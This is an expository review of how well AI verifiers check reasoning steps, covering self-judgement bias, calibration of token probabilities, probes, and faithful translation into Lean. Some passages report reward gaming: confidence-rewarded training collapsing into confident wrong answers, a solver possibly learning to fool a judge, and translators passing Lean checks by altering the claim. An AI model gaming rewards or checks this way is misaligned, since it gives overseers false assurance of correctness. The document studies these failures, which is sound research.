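Suppose a solver is right 60% of the time, and the verifier accepts 90% of the right solutions and 60% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 solutions, it accepts 54 right ones and 24 wrong ones. About 69% of the accepted solutions are right, a gain of about 9 percentage points. A verifier that accepts right and wrong solutions at the same rate produces no gain, even if that rate is 90%.

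The gain from verification was smallest when models checked themselves and usually largest when the verifier and solver came from different model families. Verifiers also accepted more wrong answers when the solver's solutions resembled their own. Better solvers were more likely than weaker ones to accept their own wrong answers.

One likely reason is that newer models already check their work while solving. Lu and colleagues searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. An error in a Qwen3 solution has usually passed one check by Qwen3 already, so a second check by the same model is less likely to catch it. The model could therefore accept a larger share of its own errors even if it has no preference for its own work.

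The size of the advantage across families is uncertain because the comparison mixes solvers of different strengths. When a strong verifier checks solutions from other families, many come from weaker models, whose errors are often easier to catch and whose accuracy has more room to improve. This objection applies less to the similarity result, but similarity and strength may also be correlated.

### Biases that remain with a different judge

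A model can be worse at spotting some kinds of error than others, even when it didn't write the text it is judging. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, planted errors in explanations that GPT-4V had written for moral judgements about images. They removed an important premise or inference from some explanations, added a contradiction to others, and added an invented detail to the rest. Six other models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, caught 30–68% of the omissions, compared with 70–94% of the contradictions and 50–88% of the invented details.

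People had the same weakness, catching 39% of the omissions and 69% of the contradictions. An omission is harder to catch because there is no specific sentence to object to. Repeating the check did little to help. When Park and colleagues ran it five times on a smaller set, every run caught every contradiction, but 58% of the omissions were missed in all five runs.

Models can find many omissions when the prompt specifies what to look for. A generic prompt caught 31% of the omissions and one that listed the types of error caught 79%, while both raised false alarms on 20% of sound explanations. A prompt aimed at omissions caught 90% but raised false alarms on 50% of sound explanations. Results may differ for mathematical proofs, where it is often clearer which premises an argument needs.

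Murugaboopathy, Daoud and Jerzak (2026), in *LUCID*, found a judge with the opposite problem to leniency. They had GPT-5-mini grade 594,690 steps from the human-labelled PRM800K. GPT-5-mini approved 83.1% of the steps, while the human annotators had marked 91.3% as correct. Its strictness depended on several features of a step:

- **Type.** On a test sample, its approval rate was 14.6 points too low for computations and 11.9 points too low for steps that verify an earlier result. It was well calibrated on steps that set up a problem or choose a strategy.
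- **Position.** In the first fifth of a solution, it approved slightly too many steps. In the last fifth, it approved 59.9%, although 92.1% were correct.
- **Length.** For steps of more than 200 characters, its approval rate was about 30 points too low.

These features overlap because later steps also tend to be longer. The researchers suggest that doubts build up over a long solution, and that the judge may confuse a step's soundness with its closeness to the final answer. A judge with this bias would be especially unreliable on the first-error task, because it would wrongly flag many steps near the end of correct solutions.

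Their correction method, LUCID, gives the judge a description of its own bias:

1. Experts label about 1,000 steps that the judge has already graded.
2. A program compares the two sets of grades overall, by step type and by position. If the judge is already close to the experts, the process stops.
3. The prompt tells the judge how far its approval rate is from the experts' and where the gap is largest.
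4. The judge grades new steps with this information.
5. A fresh set of expert labels shows whether the gap has shrunk. If it hasn't, the original grades stand.

On a test sample of 1,000 steps, LUCID reduced the gap in approval rates from 7.8 points to 0.9 and raised accuracy from 79.0% to 85.7%. However, a judge that approved every step would have scored 91.6%. On a sample with equal numbers of sound and unsound steps, accuracy rose only from 57.1% to 58.3%. LUCID made the judge less strict but hardly better at telling sound steps from unsound ones. Telling the judge only its overall gap worked about as well as giving it the full profile.

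LUCID is therefore suited to estimating how many steps in a large collection are sound. It fits no parameters for the regrading, but it needs expert labels, and prompting a model to critique steps was supposed to avoid that need. It also failed to help on a set of logic problems, where the final check restored the original grades.

### Hiding the author and changing the model

Hiding who wrote a solution is the simplest remedy, but it can't help a model catch an error that it would make itself. The six models in *Verification Mirage* did not know whose answers they were judging, and all of them still accepted more of their own errors than of other models' errors.

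Moving the check to a new conversation also removes the text that led up to the answer. Song (2026) tested this in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, using a set of 30 code samples, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 planted errors. Claude's reviews scored an F1 of 28.6% in a new conversation and 27.1% in the original one, a difference that was not statistically significant.

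Two separate reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by another model found 56.7%. The two models tended to notice different errors. Both found 41% of the errors that at least one of them found, compared with 52% for two reviews by the same model.

The new reviewer's ability matters too. The mixed pair did not find significantly more errors than two reviews by GPT-5.4, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, did no better than Claude alone. The experiment can't separate the effect of using a different model from the effect of using a good one. The planted errors also weren't Claude's own mistakes, so the result is better evidence about how reviewers complement each other than about self-judgement bias. Song also had to exclude some records whose origin was doubtful.

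### Doing the work again

Regenerating a step, as SelfCheck does, should reduce leniency, but it can't supply knowledge the model lacks. The models in the medical-image study usually repeated their errors when they answered again. In those cases, comparing the two versions would have confirmed the wrong answer.

When the second answer differed from the first, Jin and colleagues turned the disagreement into a narrow question about the image. They had the model answer that question without access to either answer, and used the result to decide whether to keep the original. In the cosine problem, the answers 28 and 152 imply opposite signs for cos 568°, so the narrow question would be whether cos 568° is positive or negative. A model that recalls the symmetry rule incorrectly might still get the sign right.

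In the first test, this procedure withdrew approval from 23.9% of the wrong answers that the model had accepted and from 12.1% of the right ones. That is useful if wrong approvals are harmful, but more than three-quarters of them remained. The procedure also cannot catch the error when both attempts give the same wrong answer.

### Using disagreement among scorers

In *VERDICT*, Sinha, Tilaganji and colleagues (2026) look for disagreement among several judgements of the same reasoning step when a model answers questions about images. A model proposes three candidates for the next step, and three differently prompted copies of a model score each candidate from 0 to 1. The visual scorer checks the candidate against the image, the logical scorer whether it follows, and the contextual scorer whether it is relevant.

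The method then pulls the three scores towards one another. If rᵢ is a scorer's original score and mᵢ is the average adjusted score of the other two, its own adjusted score is

sᵢ = (mᵢ + λᵢrᵢ) / (1 + λᵢ).

The larger the weight λᵢ, the closer a scorer's adjusted score stays to its original score. The weight is 1.5 for the visual scorer, 1.0 for the logical one and 0.8 for the contextual one. Because each adjusted score depends on the others, the method solves the three equations together. A step passes if the mean of the adjusted scores is above 0.6 and their average distance from that mean is less than 0.1.

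Suppose the original scores are 0.9, 0.3 and 0.9, with the 0.3 coming from the logical scorer. The adjusted scores are about 0.80, 0.54 and 0.77. Their mean of 0.71 is high enough, but the step fails because their average distance from the mean, 0.11, is too large. Three original scores of 0.7 have the same average as the original scores above, but they pass because they agree. If no candidate passes, the method picks the one with the best balance of high scores and agreement.

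When Qwen2.5-VL-7B wrote the candidates and also served as all three scorers, average accuracy on six sets of image questions rose from 66.3% to 70.2%. Picking the candidate with the highest plain average of the three scores reached 68.7%, so more than half of the gain came from having three scorers and the rest from how disagreement between them was handled. Disagreement alone was modestly useful for separating wrong chains of reasoning from right ones, with a score of about 0.65, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

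The three scorers check for different faults, which may reduce leniency and make overlooked details less likely. But all three are the same model, so they have the same gaps in knowledge. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the method accepts a wrong step when all the scorers are confidently wrong, and they leave measuring how often this happens to later work.

### When models share training data

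A second model can catch an error in the first model's reasoning only if it doesn't make the same one. Two models may share a mistake because both learned from the same faulty text, or because one learned from the other's outputs. Suppose the second model shares a fraction s of the first model's errors and catches a fraction d of the rest. It then catches (1 − s)d of all the errors. With s = 0.4 and d = 0.9, that is 54%. Better prompts, regeneration and extra votes can raise d, but even with d = 1 the second model would miss 40% of the errors.

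None of these studies measures s for reasoning steps, but there are signs that it could be large. Song cites an analysis by Kim and colleagues (2025) of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If each question had four options and the models picked among the wrong ones at random, they would agree a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so a stronger second model may be a less independent check than it appears.

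Models from different developers can make the same mistakes. GLM-5.2, from Z.ai, was too strict on the same two types of step as GPT-5-mini, though to a lesser degree. Murugaboopathy and colleagues improved GLM-5.2's accuracy with a bias description written for GPT-5-mini. Models from differently named families can also share an origin. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, one of the reasoning models that Tsui tested, is named after DeepSeek but is based on a Llama model from Meta.

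Before choosing a checker, a developer could test each candidate and the solver on the same problems with known answers and count how often both make the same mistake. This would test independence more directly than checking whether the models come from different companies, although models that rarely share mistakes on familiar problems may share them more often on new ones.

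## Whether token probabilities track correctness

A model that has learned the false rule cos θ = cos(180° − θ) will give it a high probability, so token probabilities are unlikely to expose every error. How good they need to be depends on how they are used. Picking the best of several solutions only requires that better solutions get higher scores. Multiplying step scores, or using a score to decide how many attempts to make, also requires the scores to be accurate as probabilities.

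### Calibration and ranking

The usual measure of calibration is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). It sorts the steps into bins by score and compares the average score in each bin with the share of its steps that are correct. With n_b of the n steps in bin b,

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) · |average score in b − share correct in b|.

The usual measure of ranking is the area under the ROC curve, or AUROC. The curve plots the share of correct steps accepted against the share of wrong steps accepted as the cut-off varies. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct step scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing.

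Suppose two verifiers score the same ten steps, eight of them correct:

| Verifier | Score for each correct step | Score for each wrong step | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.42 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.5 |

Verifier A's scores are too low by 0.4 on the correct steps and too high by 0.5 on the wrong ones, so its ECE is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.42. Yet a cut-off of 0.55 separates the two groups perfectly. Verifier B is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't distinguish correct steps from wrong ones. Rescaling with an increasing function can correct A's calibration while keeping its scores in the same order, but it can't make B's scores distinguish the two groups.

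*Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) shows how poor calibration can reduce accuracy. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, then log(1 − C) / log(1 − p) attempts are enough to get at least one right answer with probability C. For C = 0.99, that means 21 attempts when p is 0.2 but only one when p is 0.99. When p came from a process reward model (PRM), Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the estimates were so high that the formula gave about one attempt per problem. With Llama-3.2-1B as the solver, accuracy on MATH-500 was 22.8%, compared with 47.6% when the PRM chose among 64 attempts. Retraining the PRM's output layer to predict success rates raised accuracy to 46.2%, with 64% as many attempts as the 64-attempt method.

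The process reward model's expected calibration error ranged from 0.10 to 0.28 on MATH-500, depending on the solver, and from 0.24 to 0.51 on the harder AIME problems. These figures measure how well it predicts a correct final answer, not how well it judges whether a step is valid. Still, they show that training a verifier doesn't guarantee good calibration.

### What a token's probability measures

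A language model's probabilities describe which text is likely to come next. The probability of a written step is roughly the chance that the model makes that claim multiplied by the chance that it words the claim that way, and neither factor is the probability that the claim is true.

A true claim may also get a low probability because the model could have written other true claims instead. After "cos 208° =", for example, it may divide its probability among cos 152°, −cos 28° and −0.883, which are all correct. A model that has learned the false symmetry rule may give cos(−28°) a probability of 0.9. Step length also distorts the comparison, since longer steps tend to receive higher average probabilities.

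Reading a verdict token avoids the problem of wording, but the probability of "correct" can depend on whether it comes first or second in the list of options. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) found in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* that a general model lost 5.4 points of accuracy on one set of judging tasks and 8.8 on another when they stopped averaging over the order of the options.

The probability also changes meaning if the model reasons before answering. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that once the reasoning has named an answer, the probabilities for the final answer are biased. After writing "therefore the answer should be C", a model is almost certain to write C, even if its argument was weak. For the same reason, the probability of "incorrect" at the end of a critique partly measures whether the verdict agrees with the critique.

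### From early models to reasoning models

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions when the prompt listed the options in a suitable format. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) showed that the model's probabilities on such questions matched its accuracy closely before post-training and much less closely afterwards. Post-training included learning from human preferences, which rewards responses that people like but does not reward the model for keeping its probabilities in line with its accuracy.

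The problem persists in newer models. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) tested five model families on multiple-choice questions and found that many instruction-tuned models put nearly all their probability on one option, regardless of the question. Mistral's models were an exception. Calibration was also worse on multi-step reasoning problems than on factual questions.

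Reasoning before answering can further worsen the calibration of the probability a model assigns to its answer. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) tested models on questions about images, with and without written reasoning, and found this effect in most settings. For one model on a set of visual mathematics problems, reasoning raised the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.047 to 0.200.

Providers of frontier models often withhold token probabilities, so researchers may have to use the confidence a model states in words. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* had models fill gaps in proofs and give a confidence level, and found none of them well calibrated overall. At the highest confidence level, the calibration error was 0.05 for Claude 4.5 Opus and 0.12 for Gemini 3.1. More accurate models were not reliably better calibrated.

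### Measurements on single steps

Those results all concern whole answers or filled gaps, but Agnihotri and Kapoor measured calibration and ranking on individual steps, using 16,548 human-labelled steps from ProcessBench. They had a general model, Qwen3.8-27B, judge each step without writing a critique, and read the probability of its verdict. They compared Qwen with a PRM and with FxAI-DM, which their company, FuturixAI, built by adding a trained output layer to the same Qwen model. FxAI-DM was trained to make decisions in general, but not on step labels.

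| Verifier | Labelled solutions used for rescaling | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, verdict token | 0 | 0.940 | 0.211 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, verdict token | 100 | 0.940 | 0.015 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 100 | 0.954 | 0.012 |
| FxAI-DM | 0 | 0.972 | 0.073 |
| FxAI-DM | 100 | 0.972 | 0.011 |

The general model's verdict-token probabilities, obtained without verifier training, ranked steps nearly as well as the process reward model (PRM) did, but the raw values were poor estimates of the chance that a step was correct. Rescaling them with 100 labelled solutions removed most of the calibration error and left the ranking unchanged. The company has an interest in FxAI-DM's results, but it had no reason to overstate the performance of the general model, which served as a baseline.

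Despite its AUROC of 0.940, the general model did worse than the PRM on the first-error task: its balanced F1 was 68.2, compared with 72.2 for the PRM. AUROC compares pairs of steps, whereas the first-error task requires the verifier to accept every step before the error and then reject the step that contains it. The general model's F1 is still far above the 37.2 that Gadetsky and colleagues got from the verdict tokens of the older Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The models, prompts and decision rules differ, but the gap suggests that newer models can judge more of a solution without writing out their reasoning.

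The probabilities of a step's own tokens look less useful. Zhao (2026), in *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability*, had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solve 300 GSM8K problems and turned each step's average log-probability into a confidence score. The expected calibration error (ECE) of these scores was 0.186 at the first step and 0.312 at the eighth, which Zhao takes as a sign that calibration worsens as a solution goes on.

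This is weak evidence about the steps themselves, because Zhao had no step labels and compared each step's confidence with whether the final answer was right. First-step confidence scores all lay between 0.802 and 0.818, while the model answered 63% of the problems correctly, so an ECE of about 0.18 was almost inevitable. Only long solutions have an eighth step, and they probably come from harder problems. It is also uncertain whether ECE rises steadily with step position. Zhao calls the trend monotone but reports a rank correlation of only 0.27 between position and ECE, when a steady rise would give 1.

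Expected calibration error (ECE) can depend heavily on an arbitrary choice of formula for converting log-probabilities into confidence. Zhao tried four formulas that all ranked the first steps in the same order, but their ECEs ranged from 0.133 to 0.265.

### Small errors over many steps

Miscalibration that hardly matters for one step can decide the verdict on a long solution. Under Gadetsky and colleagues' first-error score, a verifier that rates all 22 steps of a sound solution at 0.90 rejects the solution and blames step 1. Slightly higher ratings change the result completely:

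| Rating of each step | No error | Error at step 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.098 | 0.10 |
| 0.97 | 0.51 | 0.03 |
| 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.01 |

If the ratings of 0.90 were accurate, rejection would be sensible, because about nine in ten such solutions would contain an error. But the product of the ratings is too low when the verifier gives 0.90 to steps that are right 99% of the time. It can also be too low when the same uncertainty affects every step. For example, uncertainty about whether a method applies may lower the rating of each step that uses the method, and multiplication then counts that uncertainty 22 times.

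Compounding is probably part of the reason why Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct accepted far fewer correct ProcessBench solutions under this rule than when it wrote a critique.

One way to avoid multiplying is to ask a single question about the whole solution. Agnihotri and Kapoor asked which step contains the first error, with every step and "none" as options, and read the options' probabilities in one pass. The general 27B model scored 69.6 this way without any labels, slightly more than it scored when each step was checked separately with a cut-off set on 100 labelled solutions.

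### Signals that simple formulas leave out

While a language model writes, it computes much more than word probabilities. *ReProbe* (Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network, called a probe, to read some of this information and predict whether each step is correct. The probe has fewer than 10 million parameters, and the language model stays unchanged.

One version of the probe takes as input the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token. Another uses the logits of the most likely tokens together with attention weights, which measure how strongly each token draws on the five before it. The probe processes these signals token by token, averages the results over the step and outputs a probability. Its training data came from about 32,000 solutions to mathematics problems. Either DeepSeek-R1 or the model that wrote the solutions labelled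 the steps, with access to the correct answers.

Ni and colleagues then tested how well different scores picked out wrong steps by Qwen3-8B. Their measure is the area under the precision–recall curve, which is high when a score can flag most of the wrong steps without flagging many correct ones. Random scores get roughly the share of steps that are wrong. The last two rows show the versions of the probe that learned from Qwen3-8B's own labels:

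| Score | Mathematics | Planning and general questions | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.129 | 0.368 | 0.278 |
| P(True) | 0.132 | 0.404 | 0.302 |
| Best untrained score overall | 0.174 | 0.418 | 0.326 |
| Best PRM overall | 0.514 | 0.595 | 0.565 |
| Probe on logits and attention | 0.461 | 0.618 | 0.559 |
| Probe on hidden states | 0.498 | 0.667 | 0.604 |

The untrained scores were only a little better than chance, while both probes came close to the best PRM or beat it. Qwen3-8B's internal signals therefore contained much more information about errors than the simple formulas extracted. Some of that information may be in the logits, but the probe that read them also read the attention weights, so the experiment can't show how much better a formula using only the logits could do.

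The probe may partly detect that a problem is hard rather than that a particular step is wrong. But it was trained only on mathematics and still worked on planning and general questions, so it had learned more than the typical errors of one subject.

P(True) did far worse here than the verdict token did in Agnihotri and Kapoor's test. An 8B model judged its own steps here, whereas the 27B model judged solutions from older models, which make more obvious mistakes. The two studies also use different measures. A good result for verdict tokens on ProcessBench may therefore be weak evidence of how well a model can check its own work.

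The probe's advantage shrank when the models reasoned at length. On Qwen3-32B's reasoning, it scored 0.585, below the best PRM's 0.613. On Qwen3-1.7B's, it scored 0.447, slightly above the best PRM's 0.427. Using the probe to pick one of ten solutions by Qwen3-1.7B gave a correct final answer 60.6% of the time, the same as picking by the model's own token probabilities. The best PRM reached 63.0%. Each probe works only with the model it was trained on, so a developer who changes models has to train a new one.

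### Confidence as a training reward

If a model's confidence tracked correctness, one could train it without known answers by rewarding confidence. Rahman and colleagues tested this with Intuitor, a method that rewards self-certainty, which is high when the model concentrates its probability on few tokens. The model grew steadily more confident by this measure throughout training, but its accuracy on three sets of competition problems collapsed after 150 steps, even though a problem counted as solved if any of 16 attempts was right.

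A model can raise its self-certainty by sharpening its probabilities, without getting better at solving problems. The reward did nothing to preserve whatever link existed between confidence and correctness before training. In a separate test, Rahman and colleagues rewarded the model for matching the most common of its 16 answers. That run also collapsed after 150 steps, because the model had learned to produce identical wrong answers.

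Probabilities from a separate, unchanging judge worked better. Agnihotri and Kapoor trained Qwen3-1.7B for 100 steps, using the general 27B model's rescaled probability that each answer was correct as the reward. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 72.2% to 75.5%, compared with 72.8% for random rewards and 76.9% for rewards based on the known answers. The small model could not change the judge's probabilities directly, so it had to write solutions that the judge rated more highly. It could still learn to write incorrect solutions that the judge rates highly, and 100 steps is a short test of that risk.

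### Correcting the probabilities

*Temperature scaling* divides the logits by a constant T before converting them into probabilities. With logits of 2.0 for "+" and −0.2 for "−", the score for "+" is 0.90 at T = 1 and 0.75 at T = 2. Values of T above 1 make scores less extreme and values below 1 make them more extreme, but neither changes their order. Temperature scaling can therefore correct general overconfidence or underconfidence, but it can't fix a ranking that places a wrong step above a right one.

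Choosing T normally takes labelled examples. On ProcessBench, a hundred solutions were enough for a similar method that fits two numbers, one to scale the scores and one to shift them. That is far fewer labels than a PRM needs, although a verifier with fitted numbers is no longer strictly training-free.

The correction may not carry over to other material. When Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted the two numbers to whole answers in mathematics, the general model's ECE on mathematics fell from 0.133 to 0.062. The same numbers worsened calibration in all four other domains they tried, and on instruction following ECE rose from 0.199 to 0.300. Park and colleagues found that temperature scaling and other standard corrections, when fitted on easier problems, usually failed to calibrate PRMs on AIME problems. A correction that treats every score alike can't adjust for a new problem being harder than the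 labeled ones.

Chegini and Feizi's contrastive rule compares a large model's log-probability with a small one's. This comparison can remove some influences unrelated to correctness, such as how common a phrase is. The difference is a ranking score, not the probability that a step is correct. It also doesn't reveal an error when both models assign it the same probability.

Averaging several verdicts addresses the false certainty that a model shows after writing a critique. Suppose a model writes ten critiques of a step, seven concluding that it is correct and three that it is wrong, and gives each verdict a probability of 0.99. The average probability of "correct" is then only 0.70. In *The Cost of Reasoning*, reasoning improved the calibration of agreement between sampled answers in all 16 combinations of model and dataset that allowed the comparison, but it usually worsened the calibration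 of a single answer's probability.

Ye, Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models*, tested whether verdict probabilities could predict when a model's verdicts were right, using 1,152 steps from PRM800K. Qwen2-Math-72B-Instruct gave a verdict on each step, then wrote ten more critiques. The researchers averaged the verdict probabilities from those ten critiques and used the entropy of the average to measure uncertainty. This measure predicted whether the original verdict was right with an AUROC of 0.680. A version of P(True), in which the model compared its verdict with the ten alternatives, scored 0.329, worse than chance.

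With an AUROC of 0.680, many wrong verdicts still look certain. Token probabilities are attractive because they take little compute, and writing ten critiques for every step loses that advantage.

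## Whether a tool checks what the step said

A proof assistant's verdict needs no calibration, because the program accepts a proof only if every inference follows the rules. But the program checks a formal statement, which a language model has usually translated from the text of the step. The verdict applies to the step only if the translation is *faithful*, meaning that it makes the same claim as the step.

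Fermat's Last Theorem shows how easily a translation can change a claim. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The Xena Project, a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, gives this near miss in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

`∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n`

Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers (ℕ) include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Anyone who tried to prove the statement would immediately notice the error. Such an error is harder to notice when the altered statement is true.

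### Three wrong verdicts

Suppose a step claims that n² + n + 41 is prime for every natural number n. This holds for every n from 0 to 39 and fails at 40, where the value is 1681, or 41². A faithful translation would be the first line below, but a model might write the second:

`∀ n : ℕ, Nat.Prime (n^2 + n + 41)`

`Nat.Prime (1^2 + 1 + 41)`

The second line says only that 43 is prime. Lean would accept a proof of it, and the system would pass a false step.

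A correct step can also fail because the prover doesn't find a proof. A mathematician may justify a step by naming a standard theorem, but if that theorem is missing from Mathlib, Lean's main library, the prover has to prove it first. HERMES also tries to prove the negation of each claim, which exposes some false steps. A true step with a hard proof is still left undecided.

Giving a prover more attempts doesn't necessarily help. When Liu and colleagues tested Safe's prover on theorems made from single steps, it proved more than 80% with up to eight attempts each and 81.2% with up to 16. It proved 72.3% of the theorems in geometry and 82.1% of those in number theory. Some of the unproved theorems, though, stated false steps or were bad translations.

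The third kind of wrong verdict comes from a missing case. A solution may go from x² = 4 to x = 2. Substituting 2 gives 4, so a check by substitution passes, and nothing in that check involves −2. The step could mean either of two things:

- If x = 2, then x² = 4. This is true, and it is all that substitution tests.
- If x² = 4, then x = 2. This is false, because x could be −2.

If a model translates the step as the first claim, Lean will accept it. If the model translates it as the second, a prover can show that the step is false. Computing the whole solution set, {−2, 2}, and comparing it with the proposed one, {2}, also shows that the step omits −2.

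Yin's *Grading the Graders*, an August 2026 survey of 17 papers, calls this problem the completeness blind spot. In one of Yin's own tests, a solver gave only a = 2 when the correct values were 0 and 2, and its answer passed a substitution check. Testing more values makes missing an omission less likely, but a finite sample can still miss one.

Yin points out that checking each step in Lean can still leave a missing case undetected. In Safe, a language model writes the theorem for each step, which determines the cases that are checked. Suppose a proof correctly handles numbers of the form 3k and 3k + 1, then concludes that its claim holds for all whole numbers. Lean will reveal that 3k + 2 is missing only if the model writes a theorem stating that the two cases cover all whole numbers.

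Yin assessed 11 of the 17 papers from their abstracts but read the Safe paper in full, and the point follows from Safe's design anyway. The survey has less evidence that better checks lead to better answers. Yin's solver, with its checks, solved 13 to 16 of 20 problems, while a language model without them solved all 20.

Complete checking may be impossible outside mathematics. Yin argues that a checker can compare a proposed diagnosis with a patient's test results but cannot prove that nobody has overlooked another diagnosis, because no formal description contains every possibility.

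### How often translations are faithful

For school mathematics, current models can nearly always produce a usable formal statement, as GPT-5.6-Sol did in the tests of the Magenta system. Single steps are also easy to put into valid Lean. Liu and colleagues' system, which used the older GPT-4o, needed an average of only 1.02 attempts per theorem. But a valid Lean statement can still make the wrong claim.

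Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, measured that difference on 227 statements from university textbooks. They counted a translation as faithful if it compiled, meaning that Lean accepted it as well formed, and if two language models each gave it at least 9 out of 10 for matching the original. Patel, Arias and colleagues (2026), in *MathAtlas*, made a similar measurement on material from 103 graduate textbooks, using a different model as the judge. The table shows percentages of all the statements or definitions tested:

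| Material | Translator | Compiled | Compiled and judged faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| University | GPT-5.2, one attempt | 23.8 | 19.8 |
| University | GPT-5.2 with tools | 87.2 | 57.7 |
| University | GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | 94.3 | 83.3 |
| University | Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | 96.0 | 83.3 |
| Graduate, theorems and exercises | ReForm 8B | 19.0 | 9.8 |
| Graduate, definitions | gpt-oss-120b | 28.5 | 16.7 |

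For GPT-5.2 with tools, human reviewers agreed with 54 of the judges' 67 rejections and with 67 of a sample of 70 acceptances. If that sample is typical, about 61% of the statements had a faithful translation, and roughly three in ten translations that compiled were wrong.

Lean's error messages, one of the tools, helped the model write valid code more than they helped it keep the meaning. Access to them raised the share of translations that compiled by an average of 49 percentage points, but translations that the judges rejected made up 22 of those points. A model can remove an error by changing the claim that caused it. Long repair sessions were a warning sign, since the judges accepted 82.9% of translations from runs of one or two steps but only 11.5% from runs of 19 to 24 steps.

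The two newest models probably did better than 83%. Zhang and colleagues used only GPT-5.2 to judge these models' translations, and it rejected 54 that compiled. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed those 54 more closely and found real errors in only four. They did not review the accepted translations, and Claude Opus 5.5 was partly reviewing its own work. Both models may also have seen the textbooks in training.

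A judge's rejections become less reliable as translators improve. Suppose it wrongly rejects 10% of faithful translations and catches 90% of unfaithful ones. If 30% of all translations are unfaithful, 79% of the translations it rejects are unfaithful. If only 1% of all translations are unfaithful, that share falls to 8%.

Graduate mathematics is harder partly because its statements use concepts that Mathlib may not define. If a concept is missing, the translator has to define it and everything it depends on before stating the theorem. Patel and colleagues report a best result of 2.6% on about 700 items with the longest chains of prerequisites. They tested small or open translators, so 2.6% is not the limit for current frontier models. Their judge was also less reliable at this level, giving the right verdict on only 75% of graduate-level test statements.

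Human assessments show a similar drop with difficulty. In *MathForm* (2026), experts examined algebra problems translated by the paper's own 8-billion-parameter model. On the stricter of two measures, 76.7% of the translations passed for an easier set of problems and 42.0% for a harder one.

Tools pass far fewer solutions in law and science. Feng and colleagues' figures for VeriCoT imply that more than four-fifths of the solutions with right answers in tax law, and about three-quarters in biomedicine, did not pass. Some of these may have reached the right answer by bad reasoning, so they may not all be false alarms.

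Solutions most often failed because VeriCoT could not find premises that supported a step. Two other methods that Feng and colleagues tested passed even fewer solutions, between 1.5% and 6.8% on these subjects, compared with 15.2% and 25.3% for VeriCoT. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that a pass doesn't guarantee that the written reasoning is sound, because the model may have mistranslated a step.

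### Research mathematics in 2026

Teams of AI agents have now formalised mathematics much harder than these textbook exercises. In September 2026, Anthropic completed a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the last item on a 20-year-old list of 100 formalisation challenges, according to Xena's *FLT* (2026). In October, the company Axiom Math published a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), Axiom says its staff directed dozens of agents, which produced 43.1 million lines of code in 24 days.

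In early November, Axiom released *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*, a translation of a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry. Smaller projects no longer need a company's support. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a frontier model can use to verify their own papers.

Missing definitions are less of an obstacle than the graduate-textbook results suggest, because agents can write them in bulk, but someone then has more definitions to check. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, support large-scale formalisation but warn that doing it badly could cause lasting damage.

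Readers also have to check which theorem a Lean file proves. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by AI, about 45% of them with Lean code. Xena reports that the code for around 38 of 290 theorems did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered every main result, but someone who knew only that a paper came with checked Lean code could easily assume that the code covered the paper's main result.

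### Proving a theorem and checking an argument

In a complete formal proof, only the final statement and the definitions it uses have to match what people mean. The intermediate results can be unfamiliar or oddly worded, because Lean checks that together they prove the final statement.

Checking an informal solution step by step requires a faithful translation of every step. If each translation independently has a 95% chance of being faithful, the chance that all ten steps of a solution are translated faithfully is only about 60%. The theorems also have to fit together. If one theorem concludes that x ≥ 0 and the next assumes x > 0, Lean can accept both even though the argument has a gap at x = 0.

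A complete formal proof, however, may not show whether the argument that people wrote is sound. While formalising the classification, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues found a problem in a published argument for one of its parts, the Unbalanced Group Theorem, and proved the theorem another way. Their complete formal proof shows that the theorem is true, but a checker of the published steps should still have reported the faulty argument.

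The project exposed many errors in the published proofs. Most were minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and missing conditions, but Axiom counted 34 noteworthy departures from the published record. The project found these because it followed the original proof closely. A prover free to take any route can avoid a bad argument without anyone noticing the flaw.

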